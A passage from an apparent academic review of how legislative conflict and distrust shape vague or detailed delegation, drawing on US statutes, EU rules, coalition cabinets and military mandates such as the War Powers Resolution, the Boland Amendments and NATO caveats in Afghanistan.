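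VanSickle-Ward found a weaker pattern on less prominent subjects, such as savings accounts for people with low incomes, where conflict sometimes produced more detail. One possible reason, under the bargaining model, is that many voters will hear of a concession on a prominent issue, so precise wording is more embarrassing for the side that concedes. When few people are watching, the two sides can trade specific clauses and figures without appearing to surrender.

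### Whether specific bills fare better

If open wording helps to build a coalition, general bills should get further than detailed ones, at least for sponsors who need many allies. Lauterbach, Volden and Wiseman, in *Policy Specificity and Effective Lawmaking*, tested this by following bills in the US House of Representatives through committee action, passage by the House and enactment. Greater detail helped sponsors who belonged to the majority party, chaired a committee or sat on the committee that received the bill, but only at the stages where those positions carried particular influence. Members without such positions did better with general proposals that left others to fill in the details.

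This supports the idea that a weak sponsor gains by leaving details for others to fill in. A committee chair can defend a detailed plan, while a junior member of the minority party who specifies everything gives potential allies more to object to. The final laws were not necessarily vague, though, because allies may have added precise provisions before the bills passed.

The measure comes from *Signals from the Hill* (Lauterbach 2021), which covers 13,770 bills from 2005 to 2012. Lauterbach searched the bills for key phrases that mark more than thirty policy tools, such as fines, grants, deadlines, definitions and reporting duties, so two bills of the same length can score very differently.

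But a bill with many tools can still be vague. The phrase "may be determined by the Secretary" counts as a tool, although it leaves the decision to an official. Lauterbach distinguishes the measure from measures of how specific the language is or how much discretion it gives. The data also leave out appropriations bills and omnibus bills, which combine many subjects. Party leaders often strike broad bargains on these bills under a deadline, so the evidence may miss some of the vaguest compromises.

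Bills tend to grow longer as they move toward passage. *Comparing and Analyzing Policy Formulation of Proposed and Final Public Policies* (Chen, Weible and colleagues) compares the first and final versions of 105 bills on oil and gas development in six states from 2007 to 2017. It breaks the text into grammatical parts, such as who must act and under what conditions, and finds that bills expanded more often than they shrank. Negotiators therefore do not usually reach agreement just by deleting details. They may add exceptions and conditions for each side, and leave one or two disputed words undefined among many clear ones.

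### Haste, complexity and limited foresight

Much vague wording has causes other than compromise. The Congressional Research Service (2018), which advises members of Congress, lists several. Drafters may write in general terms to cover situations they cannot foresee, or to let an agency interpret the law. They may also fail to anticipate a case. General wording that lawmakers choose on purpose is often broad rather than vague.

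Some disputes concern words that lawmakers probably never fought over. Gluck and Bressman note that the Supreme Court has applied Chevron deference to "student", "charge" and "percentile". The first case was about whether medical residents, who train while treating patients full time, count as students for a payroll tax exemption. "Student" is clear enough for most people enrolled at a university, and its vagueness appeared only when someone applied it to doctors in training.

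Researchers can also mistake drafting errors for bargains. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 offered tax credits for health insurance bought through an exchange "established by the State". Opponents argued in court that people who used the federal exchange could therefore receive no credits, and that Congress had intended this to push states into setting up their own exchanges. Selby's *Must Courts Respect Hidden Legislative Bargains* cites a *New York Times* report in which people who worked on the law called the phrase a mistake. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the credits were available on both state and federal exchanges.

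Earlier drafts offer a better test of whether compromise caused the vague wording. If legislators considered a precise version and dropped it because one side objected, as may have happened with the "strong inference" clause, compromise is a plausible cause. If no one proposed a definition, haste or limited foresight is more likely. This test can fail, though, because lawmakers may avoid proposing a definition that they know would start a fight. The causes also overlap, since negotiators who argue over one clause until the last evening have less time to check the rest of the bill.

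## When conflict produces detail and when it produces vagueness

The further an agency's goals are from those of the coalition enacting a law, the more lawmakers distrust the agency, which gives them a reason to write limits. Disagreement among the coalition's own members gives them a reason to leave terms open. These claims are compatible because the first concerns conflict between the coalition and the agency, while the second concerns conflict within the coalition.

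### Four combinations of conflict

Either conflict can be high while the other is low, which gives four cases:

| | Coalition members agree | Coalition members disagree |
|---|---|---|
| They trust the implementer, or don't know how it will lean | A broad but clear grant. Example: Idaho's short Medicaid law of the mid-1990s | Vague terms on the disputed questions. Example: "strong inference" in the US securities act of 1995 |
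| They distrust the implementer | Detailed limits on substance. Example: the US Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 | Limits where they agree and open terms where they don't, or no law. Example: the European Union's Stability and Growth Pact |

This table is a synthesis of the distrust and bargaining arguments. The examples illustrate its predictions but do not test them.

The lawmakers who passed the consumer product law largely agreed with one another and distrusted the agency. In 2008, Democrats controlled Congress and a Republican president's appointees ran the agency, but members of both parties worried about lead in imported toys, and very few voted against the bill. The law capped lead in children's products at 600 parts per million within six months and 300 within a year.

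The securities act also came out of divided government, but judges implemented it. President Clinton and the Republican Congress disagreed over the "strong inference" clause, and neither could be sure how courts would read it. Lawmakers under divided government therefore don't always distrust whoever will interpret the text.

The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 limits the budget deficits of EU governments. Germany wanted nearly automatic fines for governments that overspent, while France wanted ministers to keep the power to judge each case. The governments also distrusted one another to carry out the pact, since each would write its own budget. The pact enforced a fixed deficit ceiling of 3 percent of national output. It normally excused a larger deficit if output had fallen by at least 2 percent in a year, but it also let a government argue that a smaller fall was exceptional.

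These predictions apply to clauses more than to whole laws. The same lawmakers may agree on a deadline and disagree about what an agency must achieve by then. A single score for the whole law's level of detail would average the two clauses and could hide both effects.

Party labels can also hide conflict inside the coalition. *All Their Eggs in One Basket?* (2018) covers every significant US law from 1947 to 2012 that gave at least one federal agency something to implement. It uses the voting records of each chamber's pivotal members to estimate the distance between the House and the Senate. The closer the chambers were, the fewer agencies Congress put in charge of a law. The article's explanation is that lawmakers who like a policy want few officials able to frustrate it, while those who had to accept a policy they dislike may even welcome some loss in implementation.

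Its two opening examples are the opposite of what party control would predict. A Republican Congress passed the Revenue Act of 1948 over President Truman's veto, but the act relied on the Treasury alone. The House and Senate were unusually close in their views at the time. Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency when Congress passed the Deficit Reduction Act of 2005, but the chambers were unusually far apart, and the act spread responsibility over about thirteen agencies. The subjects of the laws could also explain this contrast, because the Treasury administers income tax in any year, whereas a law that changes many spending programs needs many agencies. The number of agencies also doesn't measure how vague a law's wording is, although naming several may be another way to satisfy both chambers.

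### The president's two roles

Divided government in the United States increases both conflicts at once because the president directs most agencies and is also part of the coalition that enacts laws. When the opposing party wins Congress, Congress disagrees more with the agencies, and those who must consent to a law disagree more with each other.

If two-thirds of each chamber support a bill, Congress can enact it without the president's consent. But the president still directs the agency that carries out the law, so Congress's distrust of the president should shape the text more than compromise does. Laws passed over a veto under divided government should therefore be unusually detailed for their subject. Researchers could test this by comparing them with laws on similar subjects that the president signed.

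When Congress needs the president's signature, the two are more likely to compromise on vague language if courts or an independent commission will interpret it. If the president's own appointees will interpret it, an opposition Congress has more reason to insist on detail or pass nothing.

In a signing statement, issued when signing a bill into law, a president can declare that a clause means something narrower than Congress intended, or that the executive will not treat it as binding. *Executive Opportunism, Presidential Signing Statements, and the Separation of Powers* (Rodriguez, Stiglitz and Weingast) treats such statements as one tactic presidents have used to expand their discretion. If courts gave these statements weight, a president could turn a bargain that Congress accepted into one it would have rejected. Congress might then prefer no law even when both sides could have agreed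 on a text.

Presidents also bargain over who will implement a law. According to Postell's summary of research by the political scientist David Lewis, divided government gives members of Congress more reason to shield new agencies from the president, but stronger presidents obtain more control over those agencies. Distrust alone would explain the shielding, but the effect of presidential strength suggests that presidents use their bargaining power to weaken it.

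### How the veto protects existing powers

Epstein and O'Halloran argued that adding a veto to their model would not change how discretion responds to conflict. According to Wikisum's *A formal model of the politics of delegation*, a veto does change this in Volden's 2002 model of how executives defend their existing powers. In that model, discretion depends on whether the executive can veto a change and on how the players' preferences compare with the status quo, the law that stays in force if no new one passes. Executives resist change most when they agree with the agency.

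The reservoir example illustrates this logic. Suppose the weather can raise or lower the water by up to 1 meter. Some years ago the legislature faced a president who wanted the level at 0.2, so it let the agency add or release up to 0.8 meters. The current president wants 0.6, and the legislature now wants to cut the limit to 0.4 meters. The president's loss is the average squared distance of the water from 0.6.

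| Law in force if no bill passes | President's loss without a new law | President's loss with a limit of 0.4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discretion for the agency | 0.69 | 0.29 | The president signs, and the limit is 0.4 |
| A permanent limit of 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.29 | The president vetoes the cut, and the limit stays at 0.8 |
| A limit of 0.8 that is about to expire, leaving no discretion | 0.69 | 0.29 | The president signs, and the limit falls to 0.4 |

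The veto has no effect on a new grant in this example, because the president would rather have 0.4 than nothing. The veto matters when the legislature tries to reduce a permanent grant. An expiry date restores the legislature's bargaining power, because the agency loses its discretion unless both sides agree to renew it.

A legislature that foresees the veto may also grant less discretion in friendly years. If it expects the two presidents to serve for equal periods and cannot change the limit later, its average loss is lowest with a limit of about 0.62 meters under both. Comparing the agency's discretion across those years would show no effect of conflict, even though the legislature chose a tighter limit because it expected conflict later. This might be one reason Volden found no general link between unified government and delegation in state welfare laws, though the different powers of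 appointment in those laws are another possible reason.

### Strict procedures around an open goal

A single law can be vague in some parts and detailed in others when lawmakers disagree about the goal but all distrust the agency. They can agree on procedural rules without settling the outcome. In the waste bill, the House and Senate might leave "responsible" undefined but require the agency to hear companies and residents, publish its reasons and decide within a year. Each chamber can support the hearings, hoping its own allies will make the better case.

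This resembles the way lawmakers "stack the deck" with procedure. As Postell notes, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast applied that argument to the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, among other laws. A Democratic Congress passed the act and President Nixon signed it. It set the goal of "productive and enjoyable harmony" between people and their environment, and agencies could claim that almost any project served that goal. But it also required them to prepare a detailed statement of environmental effects before taking major actions.

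Courts have enforced the duty to prepare these statements while leaving agencies free to choose a harmful project after studying it. The act therefore controls how an agency decides much more tightly than what it decides. That difference does not prove that lawmakers disagreed about the goal. A united Congress might write the same law because it cannot foresee every dam, road and airport the law will cover.

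In a score like Epstein and O'Halloran's, the open goal and the strict procedures could offset each other, so the score might hardly change even though the law had changed a lot.

### Conflict in the European Union and in coalition cabinets

The EU offers a test in a system without a president. Member governments bargain over laws in the Council, and either the European Commission or the governments' own administrations carry them out. Political scientists including Robert Thomson and René Torenvlied treat the need for consensus as a possible reason to delegate, alongside expertise and the wish to make commitments credible.

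Franchino found that the Council delegates more to the Commission when governments agree. This does not rule out vague compromises, because governments that disagree could leave a term open and keep the resulting discretion for themselves.

Schure and Verdun (2008) model these as two separate choices: how much discretion a law leaves and who holds it. Their prediction depends on a government's voting power in the Council:

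| Member state | Preferred law | Preferred holder of the discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Open-ended | The Council |
| Medium-sized | Clear rules | Nobody |
| Small | Open-ended | The Commission |

A plausible reason is that large states expect to influence later decisions in the Council, while small states expect the Commission to treat them more evenly. Medium-sized states can rely on neither and do better with fixed rules. So large and small states might both support open wording but disagree about who should interpret it.

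Schure and Verdun use the Stability and Growth Pact as an illustration. In November 2003, after Germany and France exceeded the deficit ceiling, the finance ministers in the Council declined to adopt the steps toward sanctions that the Commission had recommended. Large states would hope for this outcome from a pact that leaves the final judgment to the Council. A single case can't show that voting power generally determines which kind of law a government wants.

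In coalition cabinets, a minister can be a party to the bargain and also carry it out, much like a president with a veto. A minister usually has more information than the other coalition partners and can draft a bill that favors the minister's own side, but the partners can use parliamentary committees to question and amend it. The political scientists Lanny Martin and Georg Vanberg studied government bills from Germany and the Netherlands and found that parliament changed bills more when they dealt with issues that divided the coalition.

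Their result supports the claim that coalition partners monitor one another's ministers instead of accepting whatever those ministers write. It also fits Huber and Shipan's finding that coalitions pass longer labor laws. But an amendment can replace a precise clause with a vague one, so the extent of the changes does not show that the final laws left ministers less discretion. Strong committees may also make vague wording safer, if partners can use them to watch the minister after the law passes.

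### Whether the legislature has enough staff

Lawmakers who distrust the executive need staff to write workable limits on its power. Bolton and Thrower examined how legislative capacity affects presidents' use of executive orders, which are instructions to officials on how to carry out the law. Most orders rely on powers granted by statutes, so looser statutes give a president more opportunity to issue them.

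Bolton and Thrower (2015), in *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism*, split the period from 1905 to 2013 at 1945. Congress had few staff in the earlier years. Its committees employed just over 300 people in 1914 and more than 3,000 a century later. The Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946 allowed each committee up to four professional staff, and the number of committee staff had nearly doubled by 1950. Congress also gained better information about agencies' rules, partly because a 1935 law required the government to publish them.

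Before 1945, presidents issued about 55 percent more orders a year under divided government than under unified government. From 1945 on, they issued about 10 percent fewer. This reversal fits Bolton and Thrower's expectation that a weak Congress could not write tight laws against an opposing president but a stronger one could. They also measured Congress's capacity directly, by committee staff and spending on the legislature, and found that the effect of divided government changed with these resources.

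The earlier estimate depends on only about six years of divided government, the last two years in office of Presidents Taft, Wilson and Hoover. Bolton and Thrower allow for a president's final year and for lasting differences between presidents, but something else about the end of a presidency could still explain part of the increase. The later result loses statistical significance at the 5 percent level if the second period begins in 1946. The study counts orders, so it is better evidence of how presidents used their powers than of how Congress worded them.

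Research on the states suggests something similar. Boushey and McGrath (2016) used more than 150,000 proposed and adopted rules from 1994 to 2010 and found that state agencies made more rules under divided government. The increase was largest where the legislature could not veto rules, and agencies had the most influence in states with part-time "citizen legislatures". More rules do not necessarily mean vaguer statutes, because a detailed law can also require an agency to write many rules. Walters and Ash provide more direct evidence from statutory text, finding that legislatures with stronger offices for policy analysis delegated in a smaller share of their laws.

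Legislative capacity probably does less to prevent vague compromises. More lawyers can draft a clearer definition of "responsible", but they cannot make the House accept the Senate's choice of who pays. This is consistent with VanSickle-Ward's finding that conflict explained ambiguity on prominent issues better than limited capacity did. Extra staff should therefore produce the most detail when lawmakers agree with one another and distrust those who will carry out the law.

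### How courts affect the wording

Supporters of stricter judicial limits on delegation expect legislatures to respond by making more policy decisions themselves. Walters and Ash tested this using 1,668 state supreme court decisions and the texts of state laws. They found limited support for it and some evidence that enforcing the limits can make the wording of laws more open-ended.

One test compares the laws that states passed after 150 court decisions against a delegation with the laws of states whose courts made no such decision. Each decision came after at least ten years without another in the same state. In the data since 1950, legislatures used a larger share of open-ended words, such as "reasonable", "feasible" and "appropriate", after these decisions. They also used more words from a separate list of vague legal terms, but only in the short run.

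Walters and Ash suggest that drafters may fall back on familiar words when they don't know what judges will accept. Drafters still need a majority for the bill, and now they must also satisfy the courts. The word "reasonable" offends few legislators, and judges use it themselves. In that case, judicial enforcement doesn't settle the disagreements among legislators.

The evidence for this effect is weak. The list of open-ended words includes "may", which often grants a clear power, so an increase in these words could reflect broader grants as well as vaguer compromises. A different test by Walters and Ash points the other way. Since 1950, a higher share of decisions upholding delegations was associated with more vague words in laws that delegate. About 23 of that test's 156 regressions were significant at the 10 percent level, and chance alone would produce about 16. By Walters and Ash's best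 estimate, court decisions on delegation explain about 1.5 percent of the variation in how much states delegate.

### What happens if no law passes

Lawmakers compare any proposed wording with the result of having no law. In the waste example, the House expects a loss of 0.9 from the vague text, which a hostile appointee will interpret, so it can refuse that text as long as its loss without a law is smaller. Suppose the waste then reaches a city's water supply and the House's loss without a law rises to 0.95. The House will now accept the vague text if the Senate offers nothing better, even though it trusts the appointee no more than before.

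Vague wording suits the Senate, which can use the House's urgency to get it. If the Senate were under more pressure to act, the House could demand a precise share in return for its vote. A deadline may therefore produce detailed or vague text, depending on which side can more easily wait and who that side expects will interpret the law.

When Congress passes no new law, an agency can also keep considerable power under an old one. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used an existing public health law to stop many evictions. In June 2021 the Supreme Court let the ban continue until it was due to expire, but Justice Kavanaugh wrote that an extension would need "clear and specific" authorization from Congress. Walters and Ash recount that congressional leaders could not find enough votes for a new law and urged the White House to act under the old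 one. The administration extended the ban, and the Court struck it down. Democrats held the presidency and both chambers, so Congress failed to legislate because of conflict within a unified government.

Expected deadlock can be a reason to grant discretion. In *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, Callander and Krehbiel (2012) model a fixed law whose effects change as the world changes. A fine of $10,000, for example, loses half its real value in about 23 years if prices rise by 3 percent a year. Lawmakers may be unable to update the figure when a bill needs more than a simple majority. Callander and Krehbiel show that giving the agency some autonomy can offset this problem. A legislature that expects trouble changing the law later might therefore grant more discretion than it would on the basis of distrust alone.

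The number of laws Congress passes is a poor guide to how much it leaves to old statutes and the agencies that interpret them, because one long statute can settle more questions than several short ones. *Legislative Capacity & Administrative Power Under Divided Polarization* (Farhang, 2021) challenges the usual account of a gridlocked Congress by examining what statutes contain instead of counting them.

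An expiry date can force Congress and the president to revisit a grant of power before it becomes outdated. It gives Congress leverage over a president who wants to keep the power, as in the reservoir example. But if the public depends on the program, lawmakers may also be unwilling to let it lapse, and may renew it at the last minute with its vague terms unchanged.

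## Mandates given to human armed forces

Most of the evidence on delegation comes from health departments, welfare boards and regulatory commissions. Like these agencies, armed forces act for principals who cannot foresee what the forces will face. But a military situation can change within hours, and mistakes can kill people or widen a war, so lawmakers have stronger reasons than with civilian agencies both to give armed forces discretion and to limit it.

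### How armed forces differ from civilian agencies

In the reservoir model, a legislature grants more discretion when conditions are harder to predict and the agency can observe them. Commanders usually know far more about a battle than anyone at home, which may be one reason defense laws had the highest discretion scores in Epstein and O'Halloran's comparison of House committees. Requiring officers to ask permission can waste this knowledge. In early 2004, a Canadian general leading NATO troops in Kabul needed approval from Ottawa before he could send Canadian soldiers on unusually risky operations. *Comparing Caveats* (Saideman and Auerswald, 2012) reports that officials sometimes took 24 hours or more to answer, and that he had to look for an alternative to the Canadians while he waited.

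US presidents also start from a stronger position in war than in most domestic policy. A health department needs a statute to run a program, but a president commands the armed forces even without an authorization from Congress, and presidents of both parties have claimed constitutional power to use them. So Congress is often trying to cut back a power that the president already exercises and can protect with a veto, as with the permanent grant in the reservoir example. Judges have mostly declined to rule on disputes over war powers, so Congress relies mainly on deadlines and budgets.

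### The War Powers Resolution of 1973

After years of fighting in Vietnam, a Democratic Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over the veto of President Nixon, a Republican. The president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and must end their involvement within 60 days unless Congress authorizes it. The law allows up to 30 more days for a safe withdrawal.

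Democrats controlled both chambers, but the chambers disagreed about how to limit the president. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *War Powers*, a report on the bill, the Senate had passed the same text by 68 votes to 16 in 1972, and negotiations with the House had then failed. The Senate wanted to list the situations in which a president could use force without Congress, but the House bill had no such list.

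Section 2(c) of the final text lists a declaration of war, specific authorization by statute, and a national emergency created by an attack on the United States, its territories or its forces. But *Deschler's Precedents, Volume 3*, an official compilation of House precedents, notes that no later section refers to the list, unlike in the Senate bill. Much of the debate on the compromise was about whether the president could send troops only in these situations. The compromise gave senators the list they wanted, while members who opposed a binding definition could still argue that the list was not binding.

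Congress overrode the president's veto of the War Powers Resolution by 284 votes to 135 in the House, narrowly reaching two-thirds, and by 75 to 18 in the Senate. Fifteen House members voted for the override although they had opposed the bill because it gave the president too much power. *War Powers Resolution (1973)*, an encyclopedia article, attributes part of the override vote to party politics and a willingness to accept a symbol in place of substance.

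If distrust of the president shapes laws passed over a veto, those laws should be unusually detailed. The resolution's deadlines fit this prediction. Section 2(c) does not, because the two chambers must still agree with each other to override a veto, even though they no longer need the president's agreement.

Later disputes have mostly concerned "hostilities", the word that triggers the 60-day limit. The law does not define it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had chosen it over "armed conflict" because it considered "hostilities" broader, so the word was meant to bring more operations under the limit. Presidents have since used it to take operations out. FCNL's *Efforts to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution and the Meaning of "Hostilities"* (2026), a review by a Quaker lobbying group, describes three ways of avoiding the deadline:

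- The Obama administration argued that its airstrikes in Libya were not hostilities, because the mission and the risks to US forces were limited. The Trump administration argued the same about its strikes on boats that it said were carrying drugs.
- Administrations have treated attacks on the same enemy, sometimes days apart, as separate operations that each restart the clock.
- They have also argued that forces already in an area when fighting began were never "introduced" into hostilities.

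FCNL opposes these readings, but its examples show that a precise deadline is weak when the word that triggers it is open to interpretation. A 60-day limit binds officials no more tightly than "a reasonable period" if they can deny that hostilities exist.

The 2026 war with Iran tested what Congress can do after a president has acted. Under section 5(c) of the War Powers Resolution, Congress can order forces home by a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass but do not send to the president. The Supreme Court's 1983 ruling against the legislative veto cast doubt on whether such orders are binding. The war began on February 28, and a Republican-led Congress later began to back resolutions against a Republican president (Zengerle, *Explainer-Congress has backed Iran war powers resolutions. Now what?*, 2026). On June 23 the Senate adopted one that the House had already passed. It told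 President Trump to end the war or seek authorization, but it lacked the force of law, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Congress Invokes War Powers Resolution on Iran War* (2026). In November the Senate rejected another section 5(c) resolution by 51 votes to 48 (Project Euthyna, *Senate rejects measure to end U.S. military involvement in Iran war, 48-51*, 2026). Three Republicans supported it and one Democrat opposed it.

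### The Boland Amendments, 1982 to 1984

President Reagan, a Republican, wanted to help the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. Republicans controlled the Senate and Democrats controlled the House. Congress responded with a series of spending limits named after Representative Edward Boland. *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987), the report of the congressional committees that later investigated secret aid to the rebels, traces how the wording changed.

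| Date | What the law restricted | Whom it covered |
|---|---|---|
| December 1982 | Military support "for the purpose of overthrowing the government of Nicaragua" or provoking fighting between Nicaragua and Honduras | The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Defense Department |
| December 1983 | Spending more than $24 million with the purpose or effect of supporting military operations in Nicaragua, "directly or indirectly" | The CIA, the Defense Department and any other agency or entity "involved in intelligence activities" |
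| October 1984 | Spending any money in this way | The same agencies as in 1983 |

The first version of the Boland Amendment passed the House by 411 votes to none, but Boland and the administration disagreed about whose purpose counted. Boland held that no group trying to overthrow the Nicaraguan government could receive aid, which would have excluded the Contras. The administration replied that only the US government's purpose mattered, and pointed out that the House had rejected an amendment by Representative Tom Harkin barring aid to any group already known to want the Nicaraguan government overthrown. Harkin's amendment would have settled the question Boland's way. The House instead chose wording that both sides could support, which makes this a fairly clear case of a vague compromise.

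*Public Law 98-215* (1983) added "effect" to "purpose", so officials could no longer defend aid by describing their own intentions. The House had voted 243 to 171 to end covert aid altogether, while the Senate wanted it to continue. Boland explained that the House could have blocked both the intelligence and the defense spending bills, but the CIA would still have had much more than $24 million available from temporary funding and a reserve. The House therefore accepted a cap of that amount for the fiscal year.

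In April 1984 the press revealed that the CIA had been involved in mining Nicaragua's harbors. The House then voted for a complete ban on aid to the Contras by 294 to 118, and the Senate rejected one by 57 to 42. Negotiators for the two chambers adopted the House's ban but allowed the president to ask Congress to lift it after February 1985. Boland told the House that the ban had no exceptions. Senator Ted Stevens told a colleague that "we did not win and we did not lose". The following April the Senate voted to resume aid and the House refused, so this time the deadlock left the ban in force.

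Huber and Shipan predict that conflict between chambers weakens limits on the executive, and the 1983 cap fits their theory. The chambers compromised mainly on an amount of money and a date, where it was easier to meet halfway than on the meaning of "purpose". The limits also became tighter as the House's distrust grew.

The later dispute was over whether the law covered the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign policy for the president. Oliver North, a Marine officer on that staff, ran what he called a "full-service covert operation" to help the Contras. The 1982 version named only the CIA and the Defense Department, so on its face it did not cover the NSC staff. Under the 1984 version, coverage depended on whether the NSC was "involved in intelligence activities".

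Administration officials later argued that the phrase was a legal term for a fixed group of agencies, and that the NSC did not traditionally carry out intelligence work. The committees read the phrase as a description, so that the ban covered a staff that ran a covert operation but not one that only coordinated policy. Otherwise the president could have avoided the law by moving the work to another office.

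The only written opinion from the time that supported the administration came from Bretton Sciaroni, a lawyer for a White House oversight board. He conceded that the NSC appeared to be covered "on the face of it", but concluded that it was exempt because it had no operational role. Nobody had told him what North was doing. Still, he warned that the ban might apply to North if the Defense Department paid his salary, which it did.

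The ambiguous phrase first appeared in a bill that the House Intelligence Committee approved in May 1983 to end aid to the Contras, so the ambiguity did not come from a bargain between the chambers. The phrase was a broad catch-all. Naming the NSC would have been clearer, but lawmakers had little reason to expect its staff to run a covert operation. John Poindexter, later the national security adviser, testified that he kept Sciaroni's conclusion secret because Congress might have responded by making the ban explicit.

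*Iran-Contra Affair* describes the amendments as compromises written in "the language of trust", without the precision of a tax code. The report is not neutral, since the committees were defending a law that Congress had written, and eight Republican members dissented. But the votes and successive texts are independent evidence, and they show that Congress wrote a stricter version because of how the administration had used an earlier one.

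### The authorizations of 2001 and 2002

Congress wrote its response to the attacks of September 11, 2001 in three days. Republicans held the presidency and the House, and Democrats held the Senate by one seat. Party leaders negotiated directly with the White House, and committees did not produce their usual reports, so the Congressional Research Service's *Authorization for Use of Military Force in Response to the 9/11 Attacks* (2007) reconstructs the bargain by comparing drafts.

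The White House draft would have authorized force against those responsible for the attacks, and to "deter and pre-empt" any later terrorism or aggression against the country, whoever was behind it. Key legislators objected to the second part, and the leaders removed it. The final text lets the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against nations, organizations or persons that "he determines" planned, authorized, committed or aided the attacks, or harbored those who did. Preventing future terrorism remained a goal, but only terrorism by these parties.

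Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader of the Senate, later wrote that the administration had tried to add the words "in the United States" minutes before the vote, and that he refused. The Senate passed the text 98 to 0. It had already agreed to hold no more votes until the middle of the next week, so any amendment in the House would have delayed the law until then. The House rejected a motion to require a report every 60 days and passed the text 420 to 1.

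The near-unanimous votes, the urgency and the uncertainty about the enemy favored a broad grant. Even so, the leaders removed the most open-ended clause, which suggests that they did not trust any president with power against all terrorism. The law still required a connection to one set of attacks, but the words "he determines" let the president decide whether that connection existed. The law set no expiry date and named no country or group.

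Presidents later used the 2001 authorization much more widely than the debate that year had suggested. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Bush administration cited it as authority for electronic surveillance without the special court approval normally required. Later administrations used it against groups that did not exist in 2001, including the Islamic State. *Authorization for Use of Military Force of 2001*, an encyclopedia article, records the criticism that such uses came to resemble the draft Congress had rejected. Removing a clause from a draft therefore does not guarantee that the executive will stay within the narrower text.

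President Bush also did not accept that the law defined all of his power to use force. In his signing statement, reprinted in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (2001), he maintained the executive branch's long-standing position on the president's constitutional authority.

A year later, with party control unchanged, the White House asked for authority to attack Iraq. Its draft would also have allowed the use of force to restore peace and security in the wider region. Congress removed this purpose and limited the authorization to defending the United States against the threat from Iraq and enforcing United Nations resolutions on Iraq. The president had to tell Congress that diplomacy alone would not be enough. He also had to report to Congress at least every 60 days, which the House had refused to require in 2001.

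Lawmakers had weeks in 2002, instead of days, and they disagreed more. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* compares the law with rival proposals that set different conditions for using force and different duties to consult and report. Senator Carl Levin's proposal would have allowed an attack only under a new United Nations resolution. The final law instead let the president judge when force was "necessary and appropriate", but it narrowed the area where force could be used and added procedures. Members with different views of the war could support that combination.

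Limiting the 2002 law to a narrower area did not prevent new uses either. In 2020 the Trump administration cited the law to justify killing an Iranian general in Baghdad, long after the fall of the Iraqi government it was written to confront.

### National limits on NATO troops in Afghanistan

The US cases cannot show whether disagreement within a coalition government leads it to give soldiers more discretion. Saideman and Auerswald's study of the NATO-led force in Afghanistan from 2003 to 2009 is a more direct test, because many governments sent troops to the same war under the same alliance. Governments could restrict their troops with "caveats", which might forbid them to leave a region or to fire unless fired on. An officer in each contingent held a "red card", the power to refuse an operation on the government's behalf.

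Saideman and Auerswald treat caveats as limits on discretion and draw on Epstein and O'Halloran's work. They expected coalition governments to impose more caveats, because the less enthusiastic parties could demand conditions in return for agreeing to send troops. They rated the caveats of 16 countries with at least 500 soldiers in Afghanistan, mostly by restrictions on where troops could go and whether they could take the offensive. Many governments kept their rules secret, so the ratings are relative judgments based on about 85 interviews, press accounts and some documents.

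| Caveats in 2009 | Coalition governments | Other governments |
|---|---|---|
| Tight | Belgium, Germany, Italy, Turkey | Romania, Spain |
| Medium | Netherlands, Norway, Sweden | Australia |
| Loose | Denmark | Canada, France, Poland, United Kingdom, United States |

Seven of the eight coalition governments had tight or medium caveats, compared with three of the other eight. If coalition partners mainly settled their differences by leaving commanders free to choose, coalitions would probably have had fewer such caveats than other governments. However, the sample is small, and a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear by chance about one time in eight if the type of government made no difference. Turkey's classification as a coalition is also debatable, because a single party had governed it since late 2002. Moving it to the other group changes the comparison to six of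 seven against four of nine.

Rulings by Germany's Constitutional Court in the 1990s required parliament to approve military deployments outside NATO territory. Coalition governments therefore consulted members of parliament before writing a mandate, and aimed for broad support. The resulting mandates for Afghanistan lasted a year, capped the number of troops and largely kept them in the north, which was calmer than the south. Germany also added a remark to NATO's rules that lethal force was "prohibited unless an attack is taking place or is imminent".

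Much of the detail came from the executive. The mandates did not regulate night operations or the use of helicopters, but the defense ministry wrote cautious instructions, partly because it anticipated how parliament would react. In 2009, as violence in the north increased, the defense minister lifted some limits on offensive operations, and members of parliament's defense committee were surprised to learn of the change that July. The mandate let the minister send troops outside the north temporarily if the mission's success required it. German officials told Saideman and Auerswald that NATO commanders had never asked for such help, but allied officials disagreed.

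In countries where one person could decide, that person's experience seemed to matter more. Canada loosened its caveats in 2005, when General Rick Hillier became head of its armed forces. Restrictions on Canadian troops had frustrated Hillier when he was NATO's commander in Afghanistan. The 2006 instructions gave the Canadian commander "full freedom to authorize and conduct operations as you see fit". France moved troops into more dangerous areas after Nicolas Sarkozy replaced Jacques Chirac as president in 2007. But a French team training Afghan soldiers still needed permission from Paris to follow them elsewhere. According to Canadian officers, the team arrived about 24 hours late for an important operation in 2008.

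Saideman and Auerswald also considered terrorism at home, public opinion and national military culture, and found that none explained the pattern as well as the type of government did. Average public support for the mission was 21 percent in Poland, which had loose caveats, and 38 percent in Germany, which had tight ones. Military culture may explain some of Germany's caution, but it changes too slowly to explain Canada's sudden shift. Their later book, *NATO in Afghanistan* (2014), draws on more than 250 interviews and again finds that coalition governments constrain their forces differently from presidential and single-party governments.

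The ratings measure how much a government restricted its troops, not how clearly it worded the restrictions. A coalition could ban operations in the south and still leave "imminent attack" undefined. The study is good evidence against the claim that coalitions give soldiers more freedom to act, but it cannot show that coalition mandates contain fewer vague terms.

NATO's own plan was less restrictive than many national rules. Saideman and Auerswald quote Steven Beckman's account that the alliance wrote it broadly enough for countries to opt in or out of particular missions and rules. Disagreement among the allies thus produced a broad common plan, to which each government then added limits for its own troops.

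### Compromise in United Nations mandates

The United Nations Security Council gives peacekeeping forces their mandates. Its five permanent members can each veto a resolution, and the troops usually come from many other countries. In 2000 a panel led by the Algerian diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi reviewed these operations after failures in Rwanda and Bosnia. The panel's report (United Nations, 2000) describes how the compromises needed for consensus can make mandates less specific.

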